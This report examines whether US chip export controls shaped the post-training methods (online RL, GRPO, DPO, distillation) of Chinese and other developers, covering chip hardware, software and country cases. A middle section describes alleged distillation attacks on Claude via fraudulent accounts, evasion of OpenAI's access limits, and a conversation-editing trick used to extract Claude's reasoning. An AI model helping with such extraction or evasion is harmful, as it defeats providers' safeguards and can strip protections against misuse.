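About two thirds of R1's total chip-hours went to R1-Zero, an experimental model trained with RL without any SFT first. R1 itself took 41,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek puts the total cost at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per hour. That figure excludes the cost of V3, the model R1 was built on, and of trials on A100 chips with a 30-billion-parameter model. If DeepSeek used as much computing power on experiments and failed runs, relative to its final runs, as Ai2 did in RL for Olmo 3, R1 would have taken 1.8 million chip-hours, costing about $3.5 million.

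MiniMax's figure of $534,700 also leaves out earlier training. Before starting RL, the company continued to pre-train its model on 7.5 trillion tokens, with 45.9 billion parameters active per token. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, that took about $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations. If the H800s ran at a third of their top speed, this pre-training would have taken 1.7 million chip-hours, nearly seven times as many as the RL.

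Qwen3 provides the most useful comparison, because Alibaba trained the same 8-billion-parameter model in two ways. On-policy distillation took a tenth of the GPU-hours that RL took and produced a higher-scoring model. But the teacher was a much larger Qwen3 model that had gone through RL. Alibaba spread the compute used for that training across six smaller models by distilling each of them. A company without a strong teacher still has to train one, so distillation can't replace RL on a developer's best model.

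RL costs much less for short, conversational answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that 10,000 steps of RLHF on a model with 70 billion parameters would take 64 A100s about five days and cost $9,600.

### Training on American models' answers

A developer can avoid some RL by training on answers from another company's model. People call this distillation too, though Epoch AI considers the word inaccurate, and it differs from what DeepSeek did with its specialists. On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for each token, but companies that sell access to closed models usually return little more than text, so in practice the buyer uses that text for SFT.

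The results can still be good. DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen models on about 800,000 examples from R1's post-training, or roughly 4 billion tokens. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5%. After this training, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62.1%, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 33.8%. Small models can't hold all of a large model's knowledge, and Epoch AI suspects that models trained this way do better on standard tests than in general use.

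On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting the abilities of its Claude models in "industrial-scale campaigns", in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It alleged that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, in breach of its terms of service. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for just over 150,000, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges*. That month, OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' output, Just Security reports.

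If these figures are right, the three companies gained very different amounts of data. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, over twenty times as many as DeepSeek used to fine-tune the Qwen models. DeepSeek would have collected less than a fifth as many examples as it used for that fine-tuning. However, the exchanges may be more valuable than their number suggests if a developer uses an American model as the reward model in online RL, asking it to grade rollouts from the developer's own model. With 16 rollouts per prompt, 150,000 grades would cover over 9,000 prompts, more than twice as many as Alibaba used to teach Qwen3 to reason.

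None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the question in its R1 paper. It said that web pages in V3's pre-training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied deliberately adding such answers in the last phase of pre-training. The paper doesn't cover the exchanges that Anthropic alleges. Anthropic sells the model in question and supports tighter chip controls, and outsiders can't inspect its account records.

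On 8 September, US agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models, and Anthropic has now accused seven Chinese laboratories of campaigns against Claude. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that these disclosures don't show how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on the practice. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters review published by AsiaOne, covered more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. It found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways as China tried to offset the chip restrictions.

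American companies have made distillation harder. In October, Anthropic stopped users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a technique that had helped them extract Claude's reasoning (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). The November chip rule came as this crackdown was taking effect, and *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* (The Information) describes the two together as a threat to methods Chinese developers have long relied on. Many of them have turned to Google's models instead (The Information, *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*). Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

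Distillation fits the scarcity view better than the other savings do. It replaces some online RL with training on fixed text, and a table of methods would list it only as SFT. But a company's choices also matter. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). ByteDance can afford to buy or rent more chips than most Chinese developers can, so the ban probably slowed it less than it would have slowed MiniMax.

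The effect on safety depends on which answers a developer collects for training. VPNCentral warns that distilled models lack American safeguards against biological and cyber misuse. A model trained only on Claude's programming work would learn little about refusing dangerous requests. But if the collected text includes Claude's refusals, the model can learn those too, with almost no extra computing power.

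### Whether chip shortages led to the savings

American developers use several of the same methods, including GRPO, without facing export controls. DeepSeek traces on-policy distillation to earlier work, including a 2025 publication by the American company Thinking Machines Lab. Nvidia, which designs AI chips, used RL and on-policy distillation across several areas for Nemotron-Cascade 2, which *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) cites. Anthropic says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones.

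GRPO's widespread use doesn't explain why DeepSeek developed it when it did. Epoch AI accepts that laboratories with little compute have more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it. But RAND pointed out that American companies also work within fixed budgets. Developers therefore had reason to want RL that used less compute even without export controls, though the controls may have affected who found it first.

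*Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford paper, argues for bringing back the value model that GRPO removed, and suggests that doing so can also save computing power. GRPO has to finish every answer before it can score any of them, which is wasteful when an answer runs to 50,000 tokens. It also rewards or penalises all the tokens in an answer equally, so one mistake at the end of a proof can cause pages of sound reasoning to be penalised.

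In this method, the model starts from a random point in an answer it wrote earlier and generates several continuations of up to 10,000 tokens. A value model estimates how likely each continuation is to end in success, and training favours those with estimates above the group's average. The program uses these estimates only on problems where the value model has recently been accurate. Until then, the model completes its answers as in GRPO. The value model may also receive a correct solution from an earlier attempt, which improves its estimates.

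Wen and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on about 5,200 olympiad proof problems. GRPO's score on a separate test peaked at 18.5%. The new method passed that score with 2.5 times less computation for generating text, and eventually reached 20.6%. It also avoids most of the extra memory use that led DeepSeek to drop the value model, because the same parameters serve as both policy and value model, with a special prompt used to get the value estimate. It still needs a second set of running averages for training. The result comes from one small model on one kind of problem, so it may not hold for models hundreds of times larger. Even so, it shows that researchers outside the reach of the controls are trying to reduce the same computing demands as DeepSeek and MiniMax.

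## Whether available chips and software favour some methods

A developer's choice of method depends on which chips it has as well as how many, because it can use the less compute-intensive forms of online RL only if its chips can run them. Nvidia's H20, designed for sale in China under the 2023 export limits, is slow at training but fast at generating text, a step that online RL requires and offline methods avoid. The specifications of Huawei's chips don't show the same imbalance. Their main weakness is software, and online RL needs more software than SFT or DPO.

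### Memory speed and arithmetic speed

A chip generates text one token at a time, and for each token it has to fetch the model's active parameters from memory. A model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 16 gigabytes. An H100 can fetch 3.35 terabytes a second, so fetching all the parameters takes 4.8 milliseconds. Calculating one token takes 16 billion operations, which an H100 can do in 0.016 milliseconds. The chip therefore spends almost all its time waiting for data, and faster arithmetic would hardly speed up generation.

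In training, the answers already exist, so the chip can process thousands of tokens together. It uses each parameter thousands of times for every fetch from memory, which makes arithmetic speed the limit. The same is true when a model reads a prompt before answering. In *Ban the H20*, a guest article for ChinaTalk, Somala estimates that chips use about 10% of their arithmetic speed when generating text and 30% to 50% when training. This fits the earlier assumption that chips are a quarter as efficient at generating text as at training.

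The table compares the H100 with chips that Chinese developers use. The figures are for 16-bit arithmetic and come from *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | Operations per byte fetched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
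| Nvidia H800 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 37 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 376 | 1.6 | 235 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 3.2 | 235 |

Nvidia designed the H20 to meet export limits that restricted arithmetic speed but not memory bandwidth. The chip has 19% more memory bandwidth than the H100 but only 15% of its arithmetic speed, so it should generate a single answer 19% faster but take 6.7 times as long to perform a training update.

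Developers usually generate many answers at once, so the chip can fetch each parameter once and use it for all of them. A 16-bit parameter takes two bytes and needs two operations per answer, so the last column of the table also shows roughly how many answers a chip can write at once before arithmetic speed becomes the limit. The H20 reaches that point at 37 answers, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. Long answers favour the H20 again, because the chip must also fetch a stored record of each answer so far, and answers can't share these records. Somala notes that DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention shrinks the record by over 90%, which makes arithmetic speed matter more for short and medium-length texts. This method, one of the best-known Chinese ways of saving memory, therefore reduces the H20's advantage.

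### Rollouts on the H20

By the earlier estimate, GRPO with 16 rollouts takes 16 times as much chip time as DPO on existing pairs. This holds for a chip like the H100, on which generation takes $128NT$ and the rest of GRPO another $128NT$. On an H20, if memory bandwidth limits generation throughout, generation falls to $107NT$ and the rest rises to $855NT$. DPO rises from $16NT$ to $107NT$, so GRPO takes nine times as long as DPO. Both methods take much longer than on an H100, but DPO's time grows by a larger factor. A developer with only H20s therefore has less reason to choose DPO to save chip time.

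A developer with both kinds of chip can use each for what it does best. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared three clusters that cost about the same to rent by training models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems. One cluster had 32 H800s, one had 88 H20s, and the third had 24 of each, with the H20s generating rollouts and the H800s training on them. The mixed cluster was between 1.49 and 2.67 times as fast as the others.

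Yan and colleagues' cost figures suggest that the H20's main advantage is its price. Renting an H800 cost 2.85 times as much as renting an H20, and generating a token on it cost 2.72 times as much, so the two chips generated text at nearly the same speed. In training, each H800 was about nine times as fast as an H20, a bigger difference than the chips' specifications suggest. They also found that training across many H20s scaled poorly.

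The H20 is less useful for training agents. Gao and colleagues, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same. On mathematics problems with fewer than five turns, the H20s took between 49% and 79% as long as the H800s to generate rollouts. On a game with 20 to 100 turns, they took up to about 1.9 times as long. An agent has to read new text after every action, and reading depends on arithmetic speed. The H20 is therefore weakest on the long tasks for which offline training is also the poorest substitute.

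Alibaba's system uses this difference by sending tasks with many turns to chips with fast arithmetic and tasks with long answers to chips with fast memory. Ordinary processors run the agents' environments. Gao and colleagues report that Alibaba used the system for a week on more than 3,000 GPUs to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for Qoder, its coding product.

China acquired many H20s before the United States began requiring licences for them in April 2025. Somala cites an estimate that Nvidia made over a million in 2024, most of which probably went to China. Not all of them are free for online RL, because chips suited to generating text for rollouts are also suited to answering customers' questions, which earns money.

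### Why online RL needs more software

SFT and DPO mainly require a training engine, a program that reads existing text, calculates its probability and adjusts the model. Online RL also requires a generation engine, such as the open-source programs vLLM and SGLang, which generate text much faster than a training engine. The two engines load the same parameters but use different kernels, the small programs that carry out individual calculations on a chip.

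Different kernels may add the same numbers in a different order, and rounding can then change the total. If a chip kept only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice would give 100, because each sum would round down. Adding the two small numbers first would give 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model does billions of such calculations for every token, so the two engines end up with slightly different probabilities.

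*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the difference for each token $y_t$ by the ratio

$$k_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(y_t)},$$

where the top is the training engine's probability and the bottom is the generation engine's, given the same preceding text. The ratio should be 1. If the training engine made every token 0.1% less probable, it would make a whole answer of 1,000 tokens only 37% as probable. In practice many of the errors cancel out, but the training engine is still learning from answers that a slightly different model wrote.

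A mismatch between the training and inference engines can ruin a training run. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares ordinary RL with a version in which the engines agree exactly, and finds that the mismatch alone is a significant factor in triggering collapse. DPO largely avoids the problem because the training engine calculates all the probabilities it needs, and the method doesn't assume that the model being trained wrote the answers.

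*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several remedies. One is to write kernels that give the same result however many answers the chip processes at once. Another, which MiniMax used, is to calculate the last layer of the model in 32 bits instead of 16. For models with many experts, developers can record which experts the generation engine used and make the training engine use the same ones. Some of these remedies depend on the kernels for a particular chip, so engineers who have solved the problem on Nvidia chips may have to solve it again on Huawei's.

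Other remedies should work on any chip. A developer can weight each token in training according to the ratio $k_t$, up to a limit. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch changes as training proceeds, rather than being a fixed numerical error, and that halving the size of the updates at intervals can keep training stable. If this holds for large models, poor agreement between engines would be less of an obstacle to online RL on Huawei chips.

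After each update, the training engine must also send the new parameters to the generation engine, which often divides the model among its chips differently. In Gao and colleagues' tests, sending a 32-billion-parameter model from one cluster to another took between 9 and 30 seconds, depending on the network connection. SFT and DPO do not require these transfers.

### CUDA and CANN

Huawei's chips have a ratio of memory bandwidth to arithmetic speed similar to the H100's, so they don't favour rollouts the way the H20 does. On paper, the 910C has 96% of the H100's memory bandwidth and 76% of its arithmetic speed, but in DeepSeek's tests it reached about 60% of the H100's performance, according to Blablová and Rahman.

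CUDA, the software layer for Nvidia's chips, works well with the main tools for machine learning. Huawei introduced its counterpart, CANN, in 2019, twelve years after CUDA. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often describe CANN as unstable and poorly documented, with frequent crashes. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and other customers to adapt their CUDA training code and keep it running. These observations date from July 2025, and CANN may have improved since.

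Blablová and Rahman found that many Chinese teams used Huawei chips to run finished models and saved their Nvidia chips for large-scale training. A company could divide online RL in the same way, with Huawei chips generating the rollouts and Nvidia chips doing the updates. The rollout and training engines already use different kernels, and running them on different makers' chips would probably make their numerical results harder to match. Engineers would also have to divide the work among chips with different capabilities, a problem that *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) addresses for rollouts.

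### The T-Rex study

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes in detail how the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, a Chinese research organisation, did post-training on Huawei chips. The institute trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger version of V4, on Ascend 910C chips in Huawei's CloudMatrix384 system. It adjusted all the model's parameters, which takes far more memory than adjusting a small share of them.

With the publicly available training set-up, the chips did useful work for the model at only 11.67% of their top arithmetic speed. The institute raised this to 34.22%, which is within Somala's typical range for training. Without this improvement, a team would have needed almost three times as many chips to finish in the same time. Poor software can therefore leave a developer short of compute even when it has plenty of chips.

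Before the improvements, communication between chips took 52.2% of the measured processing time, mostly to combine partial results and pass data from one group of the model's layers to the next. The institute reduced the communication time by dividing the model among the chips differently. It also moved some data to ordinary computer memory to free space on the chips.

Sparse attention was the other main bottleneck. In this design, a model uses only selected parts of the preceding text, which greatly reduces the arithmetic for long texts. On the Ascend chips, the sparse-attention kernels took about a quarter of the processing time, excluding communication. The slowest kernel kept its arithmetic units busy only 9.5% of the time because it spent most of its time moving scattered data. Ordinary matrix multiplication kept the chips' arithmetic units much busier.

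The institute built an AI agent, AuraKernel, to rewrite the slowest kernels. Neighbouring tokens almost always used data from the same earlier parts of the text, so the agent had the chip process several tokens together instead of fetching that data separately for each. This made the slowest sparse-attention kernel 1.21 to 1.24 times as fast. The institute achieved larger speedups elsewhere by combining chains of small kernels into single ones, which made one step of the calculation almost nine times as fast.

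Huawei achieved much higher efficiency with its own simpler model. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports that 8,192 Ascend chips ran at over 52% of their top speed while training a model with 135 billion parameters, all of them active for every token. The model and the stage of training were both different, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of sparse attention alone. But it suggests that a design that saves compute on Nvidia chips can run inefficiently on Huawei's until someone writes good kernels for it.

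### Software or task

The institute gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro further pre-training on texts about operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and delivery routes. It then used SFT on about 10,000 examples, with no online RL. The model had to turn a description of a problem into a program for Gurobi, a commercial solver that finds the best solution. Its average score on four tests rose from 70.16% to 77.33%.

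The institute based its choice of methods on an analysis of 1,456 mistakes by V4-Flash, the smaller version of the model. Some, such as allowing a fractional number of workers, showed gaps in the model's knowledge, which the institute used further pre-training to fill. In others, the model formatted its program wrongly, and SFT can teach the right format. In a matched comparison, adding further pre-training to SFT raised V4-Flash's score on the hardest test from 48.73% to 59.39%. The institute therefore had a good reason, based on the task, to start with further pre-training.

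The paper gives a weaker reason for leaving out online RL. A solver can check a program automatically, and V4-Flash often solved problems on some attempts but not others. On one test, it solved 60.47% of the problems with one attempt and 80.52% with sixteen. GRPO learns from problems with such mixed results. Instead of using online RL, the institute had the model write practice problems and answers, checked them and used them for SFT.

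The software may have influenced this choice, since the institute already had to do a lot of work on the training engine, and online RL would also have required a generation engine whose results matched the training engine's. But the institute doesn't cite the software as a reason, and it lists RL for agents among its next steps. Starting with the simpler method is also common on any hardware. The study is good evidence that training on Huawei chips takes a lot of engineering, but weak evidence that the software led the institute to avoid online RL.

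### Online RL on Huawei chips

Huawei had already shown that large-scale online RL was possible on its chips. In *MindSpeed RL*, Feng, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe a system that joins a version of vLLM for Ascend chips to Huawei's training engine. They used it to train the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 with GRPO on 384 Ascend processors. In each round the model wrote 32 answers to each of 384 prompts, and its rewards rose steadily over 100 rounds.

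At the reported speed of 200 to 250 tokens per second for each processor, a round would have taken about seven minutes and the whole run about half a day. That is roughly 4,700 processor-hours, compared with 41,000 H800-hours for R1's original post-training. Answers were limited to about 2,000 tokens, far fewer than difficult reasoning takes. The run therefore showed that the system works on a very large model, but it was not a full training run.

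Feng and colleagues also tested verl, a popular open-source system for RL, on Ascend chips. When they increased the number of processors to 192, verl achieved 40.4% of the speed that perfect scaling would have given, while Huawei's system achieved 81.1%. Huawei had an interest in this result, and verl's support for Ascend may have improved since. The result still suggests that a team could lose considerable speed by relying on general tools instead of software written for the chip.

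Huawei has also used RL on Chinese chips to train its own Pangu models. In early 2025, it trained Pangu Ultra with RL after SFT to improve "reasoning, alignment, and instruction-following abilities", using both automatic checks and scores from models. For a later model, *Pangu Embedded* (2025) describes an RL system on 1,024 Ascend chips, with its own version of vLLM and a way of splitting long texts to fit the chips' memory. However, Huawei's engineers designed the chips and CANN, so they could solve problems that would stop most customers.

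Ordinary research groups can run small-scale online RL on Huawei chips if they can work around software problems, as teams outside Huawei's own model projects have done. *PEGRL* (2026) used verl on eight Ascend 910 chips to train a machine translation model with 4 billion parameters, and the results were consistent with those from Nvidia H20s. The team first had to add Ascend support to another program that its scoring models used. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) used RL on eight Ascend 910Bs to teach a small Pangu model to reason more briefly, and the model's accuracy stayed about the same. The researchers had to turn off a common tool for speeding up programs, because it didn't work on the chips, and change part of the model's code so that vLLM could run it.

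### Where companies use domestic chips

Job advertisements give some idea of which chips and software the largest companies use. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, examined advertisements from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. ByteDance sought an engineer to speed up text generation with CUDA, so it still used Nvidia chips even for the work that suits domestic chips best. Another ByteDance advertisement gave priority to people who had trained or run models on chips from the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon. Z.ai said in an advertisement that it had trained GLM-Image, a 16-billion-parameter image generator, entirely on domestic chips.

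Wu and colleagues' "best guess" is that Chinese companies often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to train them, except for post-training large models and training small ones. Triolo similarly expected post-training to move to Huawei chips first. The advertisements can't show how many chips each company uses for post-training, or whether that post-training is SFT, DPO or online RL.

Wu and colleagues published their study in June 2026, before the November rule restricted the use of rented chips abroad. If that rule moves more post-training onto Huawei chips, ByteDance and Alibaba can afford the specialists needed to keep online RL running there. A start-up with few such engineers could move SFT and DPO more easily than online RL, since neither needs two engines whose outputs match. For such companies, a shortage of engineers could favour offline training even if their chips were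 good enough for online RL.

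## What developers in other countries chose

US export controls cover every Chinese developer, so evidence from China alone can't show which methods those developers would have used without the controls. Developers elsewhere allow a rough comparison. Some have small budgets but can buy chips legally, while Russian companies have been cut off from American chips since 2022. Nearly all have far less compute than the leading American and Chinese companies. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, estimate that the United States and China together account for about 90% of the compute used to develop and run the most advanced models. Most other countries with national AI programmes adapt open-weight models to local data.

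### Meta and Ai2

Meta had plenty of chips but still gave compute as a reason for choosing DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the company also tried online methods such as PPO, but that DPO "required less compute for large-scale models and performed better", especially at following instructions. By the earlier estimate for GRPO, online RL on 100,000 prompts would have taken about $6.5 \times 10^{21}$ operations on the largest Llama 3 model (405 billion parameters). That is less than 0.02% of the $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations Meta used to pre-train it. PPO needs more compute than GRPO, but Meta easily had enough for it.

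A developer may therefore save compute on post-training even when it isn't short of it, and Meta's other reason, better results, would have been enough to justify its choice. Meta also collected its preference data in rounds and trained mainly on the latest batches, which came from the best models of the previous rounds.

Meta added online RL the following year. For Llama 4, released in April 2025, it used light SFT, then online RL, then light DPO.

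Ai2 combined the two kinds of training earlier, in its Tülu 3 recipe, published in November 2024. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the stages as SFT, then DPO, then RL with automatic checks. Ai2 used the same order for its OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models.

Ai2 used DPO in Olmo 3 as a step before online RL, not as a replacement for it. *Olmo 3* reports that training on contrasting answers taught the model things that SFT alone could not and prepared it for RL. Ai2 later extended the RL training to produce Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which performed better.

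Ai2 also saved work by training on the output of other developers' models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the SFT data for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model consisted of about 2.3 million worked solutions from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The DPO stage used only about 200,000 pairs. An American institute with legal access to Nvidia chips thus relied on the results of RL that Chinese companies had already done.

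### Switzerland's Apertus

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the country's national supercomputing centre develop Apertus, a family of models with public weights, data and code. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), they began the project because Switzerland had just opened Alps, a supercomputer with 11,000 Nvidia GH200 chips.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. After SFT, the Swiss team trained both with online RL on tasks that a program could check, such as mathematics, code and instructions with precise requirements. For preferences, it then used online DPO on the model's own new answers, much as Alibaba had done for Qwen2. An Alibaba model scored the answers for helpfulness.

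The team compared online DPO with ordinary, offline DPO on the 8-billion-parameter model, starting from the same SFT version. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the model scored 80.2% before preference training, 80.0% after offline DPO and 86.1% after online DPO. RL with automatic checks gave 85.8%, and adding online DPO raised the score to 89.6%. The team used online DPO alone for the preference stage of the smaller model.

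The team trained the larger model with offline DPO first because online DPO alone had made its answers short and brittle, not to save compute. Starting with a fixed set of pairs solved the problem. To save compute, the team generated eight answers per prompt for the larger model, compared with twelve for the smaller one. By the earlier estimate, and leaving out the judge, generating eight answers instead of twelve cuts chip time per prompt by 29%, from $112NT$ to $80NT$. Ordinary DPO on existing pairs would have taken $16NT$. In this case, a limited budget reduced the amount of online training but did not change the method.

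Online DPO took under 12 hours for each model. Training the smaller model used 96 chips, a third of them for the judge, and training the larger one used 576, about 5% of the Alps supercomputer. The two runs together used at most about 8,100 chip-hours, compared with roughly 2 million for the earlier continued pre-training.

A final stage trained the smaller model to follow the Apertus charter, a published statement of principles for its behaviour. The model answered a prompt on a sensitive subject, and a judge given the charter wrote advice on improving the answer. With that advice added to its prompt, the same model then calculated the probability of each word in its original answer. Training moved the model towards those probabilities when the prompt did not include the advice. This is a form of on-policy distillation in which the model given the advice acts as the teacher.

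Charter training ran for two hours on 128 chips, or 256 chip-hours, which would cost about $500 at the $2 per hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. The team left this safety method out of the 70-billion-parameter release because the model had become worse at mathematics, not for lack of chips. The team later traced the problem to a software mistake, inconsistent settings for splitting text into tokens.

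Other limits on the training also had little to do with AI chips. The team removed tasks that used outside tools from the RL stage because the servers running the tools couldn't keep up. However, it ran RL for only 480 steps on the smaller model and 180 on the larger. The smaller model's scores were still rising at the end, so more training would probably have helped.

### India, France, South Korea and the UAE

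*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes how Gnani, a small Indian company, adapted an Nvidia model for English and eight Indian languages. In post-training, online RL with GRPO took only 763 chip-hours, while supervised fine-tuning took about 17,200. The model has 32 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion for each token, which greatly reduces the compute needed for rollouts.

The GRPO run improved the model's mathematics, science and instruction following, but in a test where it had to find answers in Indian-language texts, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. The rewards had never required the model to use the language of the question. Gnani fixed the problem in an experimental version by adding a reward for answering in the right language. This shows an alignment risk: a developer with enough compute for online RL can still damage behaviour that its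 automatic checks don't measure.

Another Indian company, Sarvam, built Sarvam-M in May 2025 on an open model from Mistral, using SFT and then RL on checkable tasks. A month later, Mistral described its first reasoning models in the Magistral report. It trained the larger one, Magistral Medium, with online RL and no reasoning examples from other models. In South Korea, LG trained EXAONE 4.0 with online RL and then preference training.

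The United Arab Emirates offers a closer comparison. It depends on American export approvals, though it is not under an arms embargo, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that it accepted US conditions on its cooperation with China in return for better access. In May 2025, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon-H1, a family of general-purpose models with up to 34 billion parameters, which it trained with SFT and DPO. Four months later, a university in the same city released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with SFT and online RL.

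Both developers faced the same chip rules, and their models were about the same size and only four months apart. The most obvious difference was that K2 Think was for mathematics, code and science. The institutes' budgets and engineers may have differed too. In January 2026 the Technology Innovation Institute released its own reasoning model, Falcon-H1R, which it trained with GRPO.

### Russia under sanctions

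The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to Russia in February 2022, eight months before it first imposed broad controls on chips for China. Sber, Russia's largest bank and the developer of the GigaChat models, is also under financial sanctions. The November 2026 rule on rented chips also applies to Russian companies, because Russia is under a US arms embargo.

Sber began with offline preference training, using DPO to align its first open GigaChat model (*GigaChat Family*, 2025). It used DPO again for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, which has 702 billion parameters, 36 billion of them active for each token. Sber says in its model description, *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, that it based the preference pairs on the behaviour of an earlier preview version so that they covered mistakes the model really made. It also trained in 8-bit numbers to save memory.

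Chip time was probably not the only obstacle to online RL at Sber. The sanctioned company chose a method that needs less computing, and it also economised on memory, which seems to fit the scarcity view. But it used the same DPO stage on a small model with 10 billion parameters, for which online RL would have needed much less computing.

In July 2026, Sber released GigaChat 3.5 Ultra (Mitchell, 2026, *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*). Its post-training now consisted of SFT, DPO and then online RL. Sber's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* calls online RL "the headline addition of this release" and credits it with the gains in instruction following and in head-to-head comparisons of answers. The model's score on IFBench, which tests instruction following, rose from 31 to about 44. Sber also changed the model's design, so online RL may not account for the whole increase.

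The new design reduced the computing resources needed for rollouts. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra has about 40% fewer parameters than its predecessor, generates text about 20% faster and stores roughly a quarter as much data for each token of the preceding text. This fits the adaptation view, but Sber doesn't say it made these changes to make online RL feasible, and faster generation also reduces the cost of serving users.

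Sber probably had enough computing power for online RL in any case. By the earlier estimate, running GRPO on a model with 28 billion active parameters would take about 600 H100 chip-hours for 100,000 prompts, with 16 answers of 1,000 tokens to each. Memory is the stricter requirement, because at 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 432 billion total parameters fills 87 H100s before any intermediate results are stored. But DPO also updates every parameter, so Sber would have needed about as many chips for it.

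Sber has had access to some restricted chips. The entry for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra on MERA, a Russian benchmark for language models, lists 32 H100s as the test hardware. The entry doesn't give the chips' location or owner, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

Other Russian developers have avoided much of the training work by starting from foreign models. The technology company T-Tech built the model described in *T-pro 2.0* (2025) by adapting Alibaba's Qwen3 to Russian. Companies in other sanctioned countries can thus benefit from the training Chinese developers have done.

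Sber presented its newest model, GigaChat 4, on 26 November 2026, according to CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026) ("Sberbank presents GigaChat 4"). The model can work for several hours and take more than a hundred steps. Fixed preference pairs work worst on long tasks like these, so Sber had good reason to continue with online RL. However, the launch announcement, in ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), covers abilities and test scores but not training methods.

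### Which explanation fits the cases

The table lists each model's methods in the order the developer used them. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the number used is in brackets. A dash means there is no usable figure for post-training compute.

| Date | Developer | Model | Parameters, billions | Methods after SFT | Post-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
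| Jul 2024 | Meta, US | Llama 3 | 405 | DPO | – |
| Apr 2025 | Meta, US | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 (17) | Online RL, DPO | – |
| May 2025 | Technology Innovation Institute, UAE | Falcon-H1 | 34 | DPO | – |
| May 2025 | Sarvam, India | Sarvam-M | 24 | Online RL | – |
| Jun 2025 | Mistral, France | Magistral Medium | Not public | Online RL | – |
| Jul 2025 | LG, South Korea | EXAONE 4.0 | 32 | Online RL, preference training | – |
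| Sep 2025 | Mohamed bin Zayed University, UAE | K2 Think | 32 | Online RL | – |
| Dec 2025 | Ai2, US | Olmo 3 Think | 32 | DPO, online RL | About 115,000 chip-hours for all final Olmo 3 RL runs |
| Jan 2026 | Technology Innovation Institute, UAE | Falcon-H1R | 7 | GRPO | – |
| Before Jul 2026 | Sber, Russia | GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | 702 (36) | DPO | – |
| Jul 2026 | Sber, Russia | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | 432 (28) | DPO, online RL | – |
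| Oct 2026 | Gnani, India | Evon v3.3 | 32 (3.3) | GRPO | 763 chip-hours for RL |
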